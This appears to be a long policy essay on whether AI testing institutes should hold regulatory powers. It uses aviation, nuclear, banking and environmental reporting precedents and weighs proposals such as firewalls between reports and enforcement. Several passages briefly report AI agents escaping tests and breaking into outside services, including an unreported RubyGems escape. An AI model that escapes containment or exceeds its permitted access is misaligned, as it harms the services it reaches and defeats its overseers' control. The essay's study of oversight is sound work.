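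A power to demand the model might change the developer's choice. The institute can see a refusal immediately, so a fine for refusing doesn't depend on detection. In this example, any fine above 1 would make sharing the better choice again. But the American government could respond by raising its own threat or prohibiting the export of the model. The developer would then have to break one country's rules to obey the other's. Trump's tariff threat over the EU's Google fine suggests that Washington might also pressure the foreign government directly.

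UK AISI's design may still have helped Britain recover its access. Because the arrangement was voluntary, the two governments could restore it without settling a legal dispute. The White House may also find it easier to trust a body that doesn't fine American companies. The Bloomberg article carried by NDTV Profit contrasts Britain's political role with that of Brussels, which it says has "aggressively regulated tech". The October reports don't mention any similar concession to the EU. But Britain also has close intelligence ties with the US, a well-funded institute and a minister who lobbied hard. Nobody has published what, if anything, Britain offered in return. We therefore can't tell from this episode how much UK AISI's lack of regulatory powers helped.

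### Why a developer might object to sharing

A developer may trust a research institute but not every body the institute talks to, so even a fairly small risk of forwarding can cancel the advantage of a body that can't punish. Suppose, in the same example, that a government has a 10 percent chance of acting on a finding given to the institute. If the institute passes the finding to a foreign regulator that would independently act on it 60 percent of the time, the chance that at least one of them acts rises to 64 percent. The developer stops reporting when that chance exceeds 20 percent. If it expects the institute to forward only one finding in five, the chance is still almost 21 percent, and it stops reporting.

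The developer may also fear that the regulator will mistake a result obtained with safeguards off for the behaviour of the finished product, or that a rival's lawyers will read the result in an enforcement file. Araujo and colleagues pointed out that each extra recipient also gives thieves another target. But they also thought a network that exchanged information centrally could spare developers from answering the same questions in several countries.

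Adan and colleagues warned that companies might be less willing to agree to testing if they knew the results would be shared abroad. A company could also supply its model later, keep the safeguards on or stop mentioning its own results to the institute, all without openly breaking an agreement. An institute that shares one finding with a foreign regulator might therefore lose several others, and outsiders would have trouble noticing.

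A promise from UK AISI not to share a finding with the European Commission gives a developer limited protection if the model is on the European market, because the Commission can demand documents directly from the developer. It could request UK AISI's report if the developer has a copy, and its questions in August already covered outside evaluators' recommendations. Such a promise protects developers most when a model is unreleased, because the Commission's powers are weakest then.

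### Consent, summaries and tiers

The simplest way for an institute to share a finding with a foreign partner is to ask the developer for permission. This seems to have worked for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it avoids damaging the institute's relationship with the developer. But a developer that decides after seeing the results will probably approve reassuring ones and refuse alarming ones, so the partner would receive accurate findings that give a misleading overall picture.

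Asking the developer for permission to share results before the test avoids much of this problem, because the developer has to decide while the result is still uncertain. Some selection would remain, since the developer may have a fair idea of what the testers will find, and it could also refuse the test. Developers might more readily accept a narrower agreement, such as one that lets the institute warn foreign governments of an urgent danger but requires permission for everything else. Institutes could also tell each other which models they have tested, so that a partner that hasn't seen a result would at least know to ask for it. Before a launch, though, disclosing that a test took place can reveal a company's plans.

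Institutes can also share summaries that leave out dangerous details. The Canadian institute's 2026 paper on what evaluators should share recommends "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain the purpose and method of a test but withhold details such as chemical weapons questions or ways round a model's safeguards. For example, an institute could tell its partners that a model helps beginners plan a cyberattack, which would be enough for a government to warn its hospitals, without revealing the prompts or how the developer's filters work.

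Sharing only a summary would do less for the developer. It would protect secrets from thieves and competitors, but a regulator can act on the conclusion alone, which may be what the developer most wants to hide. Vaguer wording would reduce that risk but make the warning less useful. Adan and colleagues suggest secure channels like those that national financial intelligence units use to exchange information. Encryption would keep outsiders from reading a finding, but the regulator who receives it could still use it.

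Tiered membership more directly addresses who receives information. In Araujo and colleagues' version, core members would receive most of the information and accept limits on their reach. Members in the outer tiers would receive less but have more freedom to design their institutions. The AI Office would presumably belong in an outer tier, unless the EU accepted restrictions on how the office used what it learned.

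Adan and colleagues proposed different membership criteria. Core members would be countries with strong cybersecurity and an established institute or equivalent body, and they would have voting rights and access to all shared resources. Associate members would have newer safety programmes, while observers could include companies, universities and perhaps Chinese researchers. This would probably put the AI Office in the core with UK AISI. The criteria would protect information from a careless recipient but not from one that imposes fines, which is the problem Araujo and colleagues raised.

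Their original version fits the problem better but would be hard to apply. UK AISI's policy allows it to share findings with British regulators, so a body without powers of its own would also have to limit what the rest of its government could do with another member's findings. The EU might object to receiving less information than countries with far fewer duties to supervise developers. The network would also need someone to decide who had broken the rules. Adan and colleagues noted in 2024 that the network had no formal procedure for choosing members or making decisions, and the British announcements since then list ten members without ranks.

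The only known exchanges of findings on unreleased models were between the UK and the US, so an informal inner circle already exists. Adan and colleagues thought that methods for testing national security risks might also be best kept among institutes whose countries already share intelligence. Such a circle can handle very sensitive material, but it depends on the cooperation of the developers' home government. A written tier system wouldn't have given UK AISI a right to access Mythos 5.1 in September unless the US had agreed to be bound by it.

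## Evidence from aviation, nuclear power, banking and environmental law

The comparison between London and Brussels covers only a few months, but older industries have much longer records. An American programme for reporting aviation incidents comes closest to an experiment, because it moved from a regulator to a research agency in 1976 with almost no change to its promise of immunity.

### Why the aviation regulator gave up its own programme

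On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountaintop in Virginia on its approach to Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

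The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the safety rules for American aviation and punishes people who break them. In May 1975 it began asking pilots, controllers and others to report hazards, including their own violations. An FAA circular, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), promised not to discipline anyone for a violation if someone involved reported it within five days. The promise didn't cover accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Reports went to the FAA itself, which offered anonymity only to people who asked for it in writing, and only as far as the law allowed.

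Most aviation organisations opposed the programme. The pilots' union wanted a third party to process the reports and protect their confidentiality, according to an official chronology reproduced in *FAA History Lesson* (2007) on Get the Flick, a blog by a former air traffic controller. On 15 August 1975, less than four months after the programme began, the FAA signed an agreement to hand collection of the reports to NASA, which does aeronautics research and has no power over airlines or pilots. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976. Reynard, then the system's director, wrote in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that the FAA's promise had not overcome misgivings about giving sensitive reports to an enforcement agency.

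The rules changed again in 1979, after a dispute over whether immunity was letting offenders escape.

| Rule | FAA, from May 1975 | NASA, from April 1976 | NASA, from July 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who escapes punishment | Everyone involved in the incident | Everyone involved in the incident | Only the person who reported, for an inadvertent violation and with a clean record |
| Deadline for reporting | 5 days | 5 days, or notice within 5 days and a full report within 15 | 10 days |
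| Anonymity | On written request | Automatic, except for accidents and crimes | Automatic, except for accidents and crimes |
| Use of the report against people it names | Waived, with exceptions | Barred by agreement, except for accidents and crimes | Barred by regulation, with the same exceptions |

The biggest change in 1976 was to the anonymity rule. NASA's form had a detachable strip with the reporter's name on it. NASA stamped the strip, mailed it back to the reporter as a receipt and kept no copy, as the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1976) explained to pilots. The FAA could ask NASA whether anyone had reported a particular incident, but not who had reported it.

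### How many more people reported

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System received 1,464 reports in its first three months (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976, *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*). Eisenbraun (1980) writes in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a legal history of the programme, that it later received more than 5,000 reports a year, when its designers had expected 2,000, and that the number of reports rose "approximately tenfold" when NASA took over.

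The tenfold figure is less certain than the others. It seems to come from 1979 testimony to Congress, and Eisenbraun doesn't give a count for the year the FAA ran the programme. If the figure is right, the FAA was getting roughly 50 reports a month. The FAA's programme also had less than a year to establish itself, and its printed forms weren't available until late May. Even so, the FAA wanted more reports and said it made the change to get them.

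Immunity can't explain much of the increase, because the 1975 waiver already covered nearly everything that the 1976 waiver did. In the model of a developer's choice to report, the choice depends on how much intervention the reporter expects. Pilots evidently expected the FAA to intervene more than it had said it would in its circular.

Other things changed when NASA became the host. Besides making anonymity automatic, NASA set up an advisory committee with members from industry, consumer groups and government. The main aviation organisations agreed to recommend the system to their members after the FAA accepted some changes, including the removal of airlines' names and aircraft models from the database. NASA also promoted the system to potential users, and its analysts telephoned some of the people who filed reports to ask for details. The FAA could have done most of this itself, but it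 would have had more trouble convincing pilots that it had discarded their names.

Over 99 percent of the relevant reports in the first quarter included the reporter's name, which Billings and colleagues took as a sign of trust. Reporters also had a self-interested reason to give their names and addresses, because NASA needed them to return the strip that proved they had reported. But a pilot who expected NASA to pass the name to the FAA would probably not have given it.

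In an earlier programme, which began in January 1968, the FAA promised not to punish people who reported near collisions in the air. The FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1968) extended the immunity through 1969, and according to the official chronology it lasted until 31 December 1971, when the FAA ended it because later data had confirmed its first study. The programme is sometimes cited as evidence that immunity makes people report. Eisenbraun writes that the agency withdrew the immunity after about a year, reports fell dramatically and the programme collapsed, but his timing conflicts with both FAA documents' dates. Reports may have fallen after the immunity ended, but Eisenbraun gives no numbers, and his source was testimony from people campaigning to keep immunity in the NASA system.

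His history of the near-collision programme is more useful on the causes of distrust. Pilots and controllers who had supplied the data believed the FAA had kept it from them and had manipulated or left out parts of it. They doubted the agency's honesty about the findings as well as its promises about punishment. A research-only AI institute can't fine anyone, but it could lose trust in the same way if it suppressed embarrassing results.

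### What the regulator gained and lost

The FAA still learned about hazards without knowing who had reported them. In one case, controllers at Las Vegas cleared a pilot to descend at night to 3,500 feet over mountainous country. He had to ask at least three times before anyone told him that the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. His report to NASA was the second of its kind. NASA alerted the FAA, which changed its procedures at Las Vegas.

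In its first quarter, NASA sent out 130 alert bulletins about possible dangers. By mid-August it had received 108 replies from the FAA and others, and 70 of these described action to fix the problem. In 19 of those cases, somebody was already working on the problem when the bulletin arrived. The regulator therefore learned of problems it might have missed, though not quite as many as the 70 replies suggest.

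The immunity did have drawbacks. Langhorne Bond, who headed the FAA, told Congress in 1979 that the agency had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, but that the waiver had prevented another 116. One airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have broken a rule. Bond also said that his regional directors had learned nothing significant from the system that they didn't already know. That is hard to reconcile with the replies to the first bulletins, in which new fixes far outnumbered those already under way.

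Congressman John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, answered that the agency had caused much of the damage itself. In about 28 percent of the blocked cases, the FAA had failed to ask NASA in time whether a report existed, and he blamed faults in the agency's equipment or procedures for another 40 percent. NASA's managers looked at about 3,300 FAA queries from 1978 and found matching reports for only 175. Twenty-one of those appeared to involve conduct that the waiver didn't protect, so the FAA could have pursued them anyway.

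Bond had wanted to remove the waiver. The July 1979 compromise protected only the person who filed the report, and the FAA could still investigate and record a violation. Reynard separates two protections that people often confuse. "Use immunity" stops an agency from using the report itself. "Transactional immunity" spares the reporter from punishment for the event, even if the agency learns of it from another source. He thought a reporting system needed use immunity but might succeed without transactional immunity.

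The later numbers support him to some extent, since the system kept growing under the narrower waiver. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives an average of about 400 reports a month at the start and 8,841 a month in 2023. Air traffic has grown a great deal since the 1970s, and cabin crew and other groups now send many reports, so nobody can say how many more would have come in under the old waiver. But the growth suggests that a government can punish violations it discovers by other means and still receive reports, provided it doesn't use the reports for enforcement.

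A firewall for AI reports would be a form of use immunity, and the NASA case is probably the best evidence that one can work. It also shows why a research-only body can't create one alone. NASA could promise to protect names, but only the FAA could promise not to punish, and in 1979 the FAA's administrator tried to withdraw that promise against the wishes of the system's advisers. Likewise, an AI institute can't promise that a regulator in its own country won't punish a company for what it reports. The federal practices of October 2026 include no such protection for companies.

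The comparison is seriously limited because NASA's reports come mostly from individuals describing their own mistakes, such as pilots who fear losing their licences. An AI developer reports as a company, after lawyers and executives have considered the effect on a launch or a share sale. NASA's system therefore seems closer to a reporting channel for laboratory staff than to an agreement between an institute and OpenAI. Removing names also works better when thousands of people do the same job. If a report described an unreleased model that had escaped from a test and broken into a software platform, deleting the company's name would do little to hide which company it was.

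### Environmental inspectors and voluntary confessions

*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) tested whether inspections and fines reduce the number of violations that companies report voluntarily, as would be expected if punishment simply silenced people. It used data on the US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy, which rewards self-reporting with lower fines, to examine which facilities used the policy and whether the government had recently taken enforcement measures against them.

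Recent enforcement and immunity from prosecution for disclosed violations both made facilities more likely to report their own violations. This is consistent with economic theory, which predicts more voluntary reports when companies have both a reason to fear discovery and a reward for coming forward.

The result is a good reason to doubt that regulators always deter firms from reporting problems. However, the government doesn't choose which factories to inspect at random, so those it inspects may have more violations to report. The data also can't show what companies kept hidden. A recently inspected company might disclose a late form or a missing permit but not a leak.

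In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short later found that regulators turned their attention away from facilities that had disclosed violations, and that these facilities went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. This makes it less likely that companies were mainly disclosing minor violations to distract inspectors, a danger Pfaff and Sanchirico had raised.

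The aviation and environmental results seem to conflict, because pilots avoided reporting to a regulator while factories reported their own violations to one. The difference may lie in what the regulator could find without help. An inspector can measure a factory's emissions and compare them with its permit, so companies report violations they expect an inspector to find. The FAA had no way of discovering what a tired pilot thought a controller had said, especially when the flight landed safely. Someone who alone knows about a mistake has to trust whoever receives the report before disclosing it.

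AI developers hold both kinds of information. Outsiders can test the hacking skills of a model on sale, much as they can observe smoke from a chimney. But if an agent misbehaves inside the company and stops before anyone outside notices, regulators may depend on the company to tell them, much as they depend on pilots to report their own mistakes. OpenAI's unreported RubyGems escape falls between the two because the models had reached an outside service.

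### Nuclear power after two reorganisations

Until the mid-1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. Critics thought an agency responsible for promoting an industry would regulate it too leniently. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the commission. Its regulatory work went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975, and its development work went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

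In the 1974 act, Congress separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation and gave the NRC its own research office, so the regulator could check safety claims without relying on the agency that wanted more reactors. For AI, the act is a better argument against giving one body both supervision and industrial policy than against putting testers inside a regulator. The European AI Office and Britain's science ministry both fall short of that standard, since each also promotes AI.

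A few years later, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in March 1979, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which has no legal powers. Its teams, which include staff borrowed from other plants, inspect each member's reactors and give its managers a confidential rating. Executives from other utilities learn how a plant compares, and a poor rating can raise its insurance premium. If a utility ignores INPO's advice, the NRC can still fine it or shut the plant.

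INPO and the NRC share information under a memorandum of agreement. INPO supplies reports on events at plants, and NRC inspectors can read its plant evaluations, though the public can't. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold some of INPO's event reports from campaigners who had requested them. The judges held that the government could keep information confidential if the supplier had given it voluntarily and would not normally publish it, partly because suppliers might otherwise stop providing it.

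A body without enforcement powers, such as the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), can hold frank discussions with companies and still tell the enforcer, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), what it learns. This arrangement has lasted, although an AI developer afraid of enforcement would expect it to fail. Perhaps it works because the NRC has its own inspectors at the plants and would hear of a serious problem anyway, so a utility loses little by telling INPO first. The drawback is that outsiders can't easily judge whether INPO's ratings are honest or whether the NRC acts on them.

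Utilities also had unusually good reasons to cooperate. In 1979 most of them sold electricity in separate territories, so a utility could advise its neighbour without helping a competitor. Another accident anywhere might have turned the public against every reactor in the country. AI developers compete for the same customers, and one may gain business when a rival suffers a scandal. Anyone proposing an industry-run AI regulator has to explain why developers would be as open with each other as the utilities were.

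### What bank supervisors know that forecasters don't

The banking evidence concerns how governments use confidential information once they have it. American bank examiners rate each bank from 1, the best, to 5, the worst. In the 1990s the ratings were called CAMEL, after the five things examiners assessed: capital, assets, management, earnings and liquidity. The ratings are secret because news of a bad one could start a run on the bank.

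Peek, Rosengren and Tootell (1999), in *Is Bank Supervision Central to Central Banking?*, asked whether these ratings would help the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to steer the economy. They tested whether existing forecasts of inflation and unemployment would have been more accurate with one added figure, the share of bank assets held by the worst-rated banks. It significantly improved the forecasts of private economists, who couldn't see the ratings, and could also have improved those of the Federal Reserve's own staff. They also found that the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee used supervisory information, and argued that governments should weigh this benefit before taking supervision away from a central bank.

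Governments were doing that at the time, so the finding mattered in practice. But it came from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, which supervises banks and had something to lose from such reforms. The link between the two jobs is still plausible, because an examiner who has read a bank's loan files may see a slowdown coming before it appears in public statistics.

For AI, this supports keeping technical staff close to the officials who can compel developers to disclose information. Incident records that the Commission collects from a developer to check compliance might also help a government predict how soon criminals will be able to attack hospitals with cheap models. A research-only body would get the same records only if developers volunteered them.

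The study does not show that one organisation has to do both jobs. The Federal Reserve examines only some American banks and gets ratings for the others from fellow agencies, so institutions can share information if the law and the agencies allow it. Combining the two jobs also does not guarantee that anyone will use what is learned in one to do the other. If the ratings could still have improved the staff's forecasts, the Federal Reserve was not making full use of information already available to it.

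The study also doesn't show whether bankers would have been more candid with a body that didn't regulate them. Examiners have a legal right to see a bank's books, and the study measured only the value of what they found. Secrecy is also easier to keep with thousands of banks. An economist can publish a forecast based on all their ratings without revealing any one of them, but a forecast based on secret tests of four AI models would come close to revealing the results.

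### How closely AI resembles these industries

The four records come from industries that differ in how many people or firms report, how often something goes wrong, what firms want to hide and who owns them. The AI industry doesn't closely resemble these industries in most of those respects.

| Field | Who supplies information | How often events occur | What suppliers want to protect | Foreign ownership |
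|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Very many individual workers | Thousands of reports a month | Licences and reputations | Matters little, as reporters mostly work in American airspace |
| Nuclear power | A few dozen operators at most | Accidents rare, minor events common | Security details and poor ratings | American law bars foreign control of a reactor licence |
| Banking | Thousands of banks in the 1990s | Regular examinations, occasional failures | Weaknesses that could cause a run | Common, but branches and subsidiaries answer to local supervisors |
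| Environmental law | Many thousands of facilities | Violations common | Violations and some industrial secrets | Matters little, as the facility is within reach |
| Advanced AI | Perhaps 5 to 15 leading developers | Serious incidents few but increasingly reported | Weights, safeguards and unreleased abilities | Most leading developers are foreign to the institutes outside the US |

The small number of developers weakens the case for anonymous reporting but makes supervision easier. A regulator could keep a team at each leading AI laboratory, much as the NRC does at nuclear plants, whereas it couldn't put an inspector in every factory. An AI institute also depends far more on each developer's trust than the FAA did on any single pilot's.

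Learning from reports alone is harder when events are rare. The designers of NASA's reporting system wanted a large collection because a report that looks trivial by itself can reveal a pattern when read with fifty others. AI developers may have enough near misses for this, but only if they record and share agents' small departures from instructions. A duty to report only serious harm would produce far fewer cases, just as a system that collected only plane crashes would have missed the first crew's near miss outside Dulles.

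Nuclear power is most instructive on secrecy, since the nuclear and AI industries both hold information that could help someone cause mass casualties. Stein and colleagues (2024) considered this problem in *Public vs Private Bodies*, which draws on nine auditing regimes from other industries to decide who should examine advanced AI. They compared the conditions under which public or private auditors worked well, then matched those conditions to AI's risks, the sensitivity of its information and the cost of checking developers' claims.

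Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's internals. Private auditors under public oversight could handle company governance, security and tests that need only a model's inputs and outputs. This leaves open whether the public testers should sit in a research institute or a regulator. But the researchers also say the testers need extensive access to models and facilities, and a body has trouble guaranteeing that access if developers can refuse it.

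They suggest that large jurisdictions such as the EU and the US might need hundreds of staff for this work, as they do in nuclear safety and the life sciences. That is far more than the AI Office's safety unit has. If companies confess what they expect inspectors to find, as the environmental evidence indicates, a unit this small may get less from its legal powers than the size of the possible fines suggests.

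The largest difference between these precedents and the situation in London or Brussels is that regulators there would be overseeing foreign-owned AI developers. American environmental inspectors can visit a Japanese company's factory in Ohio because it is on American soil. An AI model's weights, by contrast, may never leave the United States, and the US government can ask the developer to withhold the model, as the White House did in September 2026. The evidence that inspections and enforcement produce information therefore applies best to the United States, although no federal regulator there yet has such powers over AI developers.

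## Proposals for combining research and regulation

Most institutional designs proposed for AI have never been tried, so the case for them rests largely on forecasts by people who have tested models, built them or supervised other industries. These forecasts deserve the most weight when the expert has seen the problem first-hand and has nothing to gain from the remedy, but few people in AI meet both conditions.

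### Experts and their interests

In the months before May 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute spoke to dozens of people who worked on AI evaluations in companies, universities and civil society, and to specialists in the safety rules of industries such as pharmaceuticals. It concluded that tests help to explore what a model can do but can't show that it is safe. A developer can train a model on the test questions, or choose tests on which it does well. Much of the danger depends on what someone builds with the model and who uses it, which a test of the model alone can't cover.

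Many of the evaluators thought current practice suited companies better than the public or regulators. That complaint would be most convincing if it came from company staff, but the institute did not say who made it.

The interviews are better evidence about the limits of testing than about who should hold legal powers. The institute's own argument about powers drew on a comparison with medicines, where the regulator sets the standards and can refuse to let a drug go on sale. It wanted UK AISI and other regulators to be able to demand models, training data and documents, and to block unsafe releases. It noted that such regulatory systems typically cost more than £100 million a year, about 50% more than UK AISI now receives, and suggested that fees or levies on industry might be necessary.

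Four months later, a group from industry, academia and civil society took a different view in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024). They wanted to give UK AISI a basis in law, but warned that it would lose its standing as a trusted technical body if it became a regulator. The companies in the group had an obvious interest in a tester that couldn't fine them. The warning is still useful, because a company that says it would trust a regulator less may well act on that distrust.

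In February 2026, Britain's equality, data-protection and communications regulators told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that they preferred a coordinating body to a single AI regulator, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). They said they lacked money more than powers. They have an interest in the outcome, since a new regulator might take over work that a coordinating body would leave with them. Their evidence also mainly concerned discrimination and similar harms, so it has little bearing on how to examine a model that can attack a power grid.

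Microsoft and Meta told the same committee that they would welcome more consistent standards across countries, which would also save them from meeting many different sets of rules. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports that Meta's witness praised UK AISI as "a global thought leader". Meta risks little by praising the institute, since the institute can't compel it to do anything.

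OpenAI has gone further and called for mandatory rules for the largest developers, with independent assessments and conditions for slowing or stopping development. TechRadar's *'Nowhere in the world, including the UK'* points out that a rich company can afford expensive testing much more easily than a smaller competitor can, so such rules may be less contrary to OpenAI's interest than they seem.

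### Britain's delayed bill

In 2024, the British government was planning a bill to make developers' voluntary safety commitments binding, according to press reports cited by the Tony Blair Institute's group. Under the reported plan, the bill would also turn UK AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but don't run. MLex's *UK businesses could see an AI bill by April 2026* later reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute thought a draft could appear by April or May 2026 if a consultation began in October 2025. No bill had appeared by September 2026, when Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported frustration in the House of Lords at the broken promise. By then Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister.

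On 13 July 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute renewed its call for legislation, this time asking for a dedicated regulator. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the regulator would compel access for testing, set conditions for release and step in when it identified harm. The institute praised UK AISI's technical skill but said its work was disconnected from regulatory action.

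A few weeks later, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' break-ins, AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Reuters that the government would consider compulsory testing before release if it would help keep people safe. According to ITPro's *Reports*, he did not want to obsess "only with the mechanism", which left the government free not to require testing as long as developers cooperated.

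On 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which includes members of both Houses of Parliament, published a report calling for an AI bill and a single independent body that could write codes of practice, require transparency and impose sanctions (ITPro, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, had also introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to prohibit artificial superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as a system able to damage national security by neutralising or evading human authorities (Mondaq, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026). It lacked government support and had little chance of becoming law.

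On 17 November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credited UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but warned that its dependence on developers' goodwill put this work at risk. The next day, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British safeguards, including no legal right to see models, no duty to report incidents and no power to stop a release. The cross-party committee of MPs wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session.

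Burnham gave the government's latest position on 30 November. He read MPs part of a letter in which UK AISI said, with much uncertainty, that AI's abilities could outgrow people's capacity to oversee them. His use of the letter shows that a research-only body can influence a prime minister. 10 Downing Street's account of the hearing, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, describes the international agreement he wants, under which developers would be open about risks, report incidents quickly and let independent experts check their work. For now, he has asked companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with evaluation.

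### Letting the institute demand models

Parliament could give UK AISI the power to demand access to a model without letting it punish anyone for the test results. The institute would send the developer a notice naming the model, the version and the kind of access it needed. It would then test the model and report to the developer and ministers. If the developer refused access, the institute would ask a court to enforce the notice, and the developer would face a penalty only for the refusal.

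A legally independent research body with the power to compel access but no regulatory role would combine parts of two proposals. In 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted UK AISI to have powers to compel access and to block releases. The Tony Blair Institute's group wanted a legally independent body with no regulatory role. It compared this body to the National Data Guardian, which gives guidance on health data while the Information Commissioner's Office enforces the law. The group also noted that an earlier government had promised its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation independence but never granted it, which the group thought had made the centre less effective.

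If the institute had a legal right of access to models, developers could not refuse a test and would have little more reason to fear the result. But the institute could not act on what it found. Ritchie made this criticism of the current UK AISI in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, and the Ada Lovelace Institute called assessments meaningless without a power to block dangerous models.

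UK AISI's tests have led Anthropic to strengthen its filters, and a warning to hospitals or banks can help even if the model goes on sale, so "meaningless" is too strong. The criticism is more convincing when a developer can't remove a dangerous ability and won't delay the launch. A company could also obey the notice but stop returning the testers' calls, which would leave the institute with the model but without some of the informal explanations that make testing quicker and better.

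### A regulator that takes the institute's advice

The business committee would give a new regulator, separate from UK AISI, the power to act. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, UK AISI would supply technical evidence, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, and the regulator would enforce the limits. Developers of high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence, give independent evaluators meaningful access, and report incidents and near misses. The regulator could pause risky training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service already on sale. An important change in a model's abilities or safeguards would lead to a new assessment.

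The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2026 proposal is similar, and so is the Australian government's plan. The business committee also hopes Britain can sell AI testing services abroad, so it has an economic reason to want demand for independent verification.

However, developers may come to see UK AISI as doing the regulator's testing. In the earlier example, developers stopped reporting to a research-only body once the chance of government action passed 20 percent. A law requiring the institute to forward every finding could easily raise the chance above 20 percent.

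Supporters can reply that the regulator would no longer depend on what developers chose to tell UK AISI, because the law would require safety evidence and incident reports. The government would probably lose information that the required reports don't cover, such as an engineer's doubts about an odd result. The bill could let UK AISI keep such information confidential unless it revealed a serious danger.

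A British regulator would also have limited leverage over American companies. The committee acknowledges that most leading developers are based in the US and China, beyond British jurisdiction. In 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute suggested making access to models a condition of doing business in a market of nearly 70 million people. That might persuade a developer that wanted to sell in Britain to grant access, but a sales ban wouldn't give British testers a model that the White House had asked the developer to withhold.

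### One authority divided by a firewall

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) says that the agency could block models from its first day. It would restrict Anthropic's competitors as well as Anthropic. Anthropic may also prefer a procedure set out in law to sudden restrictions like those the White House put on its models in the summer. In Britain, the human rights committee has proposed a single regulator that would likewise combine oversight with sanctions.

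An authority like this could add a firewall separating developers' reports from enforcement, to encourage developers to submit them. The idea draws on older arrangements, such as NASA's handling of pilots' reports and the US law on reporting cyber incidents.

1. The developer sends the finding to the authority's technical unit through a protected channel, and the unit records the date and contents.
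2. The technical staff repeat the test and discuss repairs with the developer.
3. If the danger is serious, they tell the officials who can delay or restrict the model, but not the staff who bring cases for fines.
4. If those staff later open a case about the same events, they must show that their evidence came from somewhere else, such as an inspection or a whistleblower.

The last step is the hardest to write into law. If the rule only stops staff from using the report itself as evidence, they could read that an agent escaped on 3 March, demand that day's computer logs and build their case on those. But if the rule also covers any evidence the report leads them to, a developer that had deliberately broken the law could protect itself by confessing before anyone else found out.

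A workable rule would probably protect the report and any leads taken from it, but not deliberate violations or anything the developer already had a duty to report. Staff could keep a sealed, dated file of the evidence they held before the report arrived, to prove they had not relied on the report.

The earlier reporting model shows how much a firewall might help. Suppose that, of the 10 an intervention by the regulator cost the developer, 4 was a fine and 6 was the cost of delay. The chance of intervention is still 0.6 and the benefit of reporting 2. Once the firewall removes the fine, reporting costs the developer (0.6 × 6) − 2 = 1.6 on average, instead of (0.6 × 10) − 2 = 4. To make silence the worse choice, the penalty for concealment now has to exceed 16 when the testers are weak and 4 when they are strong, compared with 40 and 10 before. The developer still has a reason to stay silent,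 because any sensible firewall would let the authority delay a dangerous model.

A sceptical developer would object that technical and enforcement staff answer to the same director, who will hear about any serious finding and could change the rule after a scandal. The promise would be more believable if a statute set the limits and courts could dismiss cases that broke them, but some violators would then escape fines, as some pilots did under NASA's system.

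*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) proposes a related safeguard for an industry-funded body. The public would see unclassified ratings, the developer would get confidential findings, and officials with security clearance would see the classified details. These tiers limit who can read a finding but not how readers may use it, so they would protect a developer from fines only if enforcement staff could not see the confidential findings.

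### A standards body that developers pay for

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates stockbrokers. The industry funds FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that most of the new body's board would be independent technical experts, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers.

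At first, developers would voluntarily share their models up to 30 days before release. The body would write and run the tests, working with federal agencies and national laboratories where national security was involved. According to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety standards*, developers would also work with the body to fix serious weaknesses found after release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before it could go on sale in the US. The rules would cover the most capable models from any country, including those with public weights, but not less capable systems from start-ups or universities.

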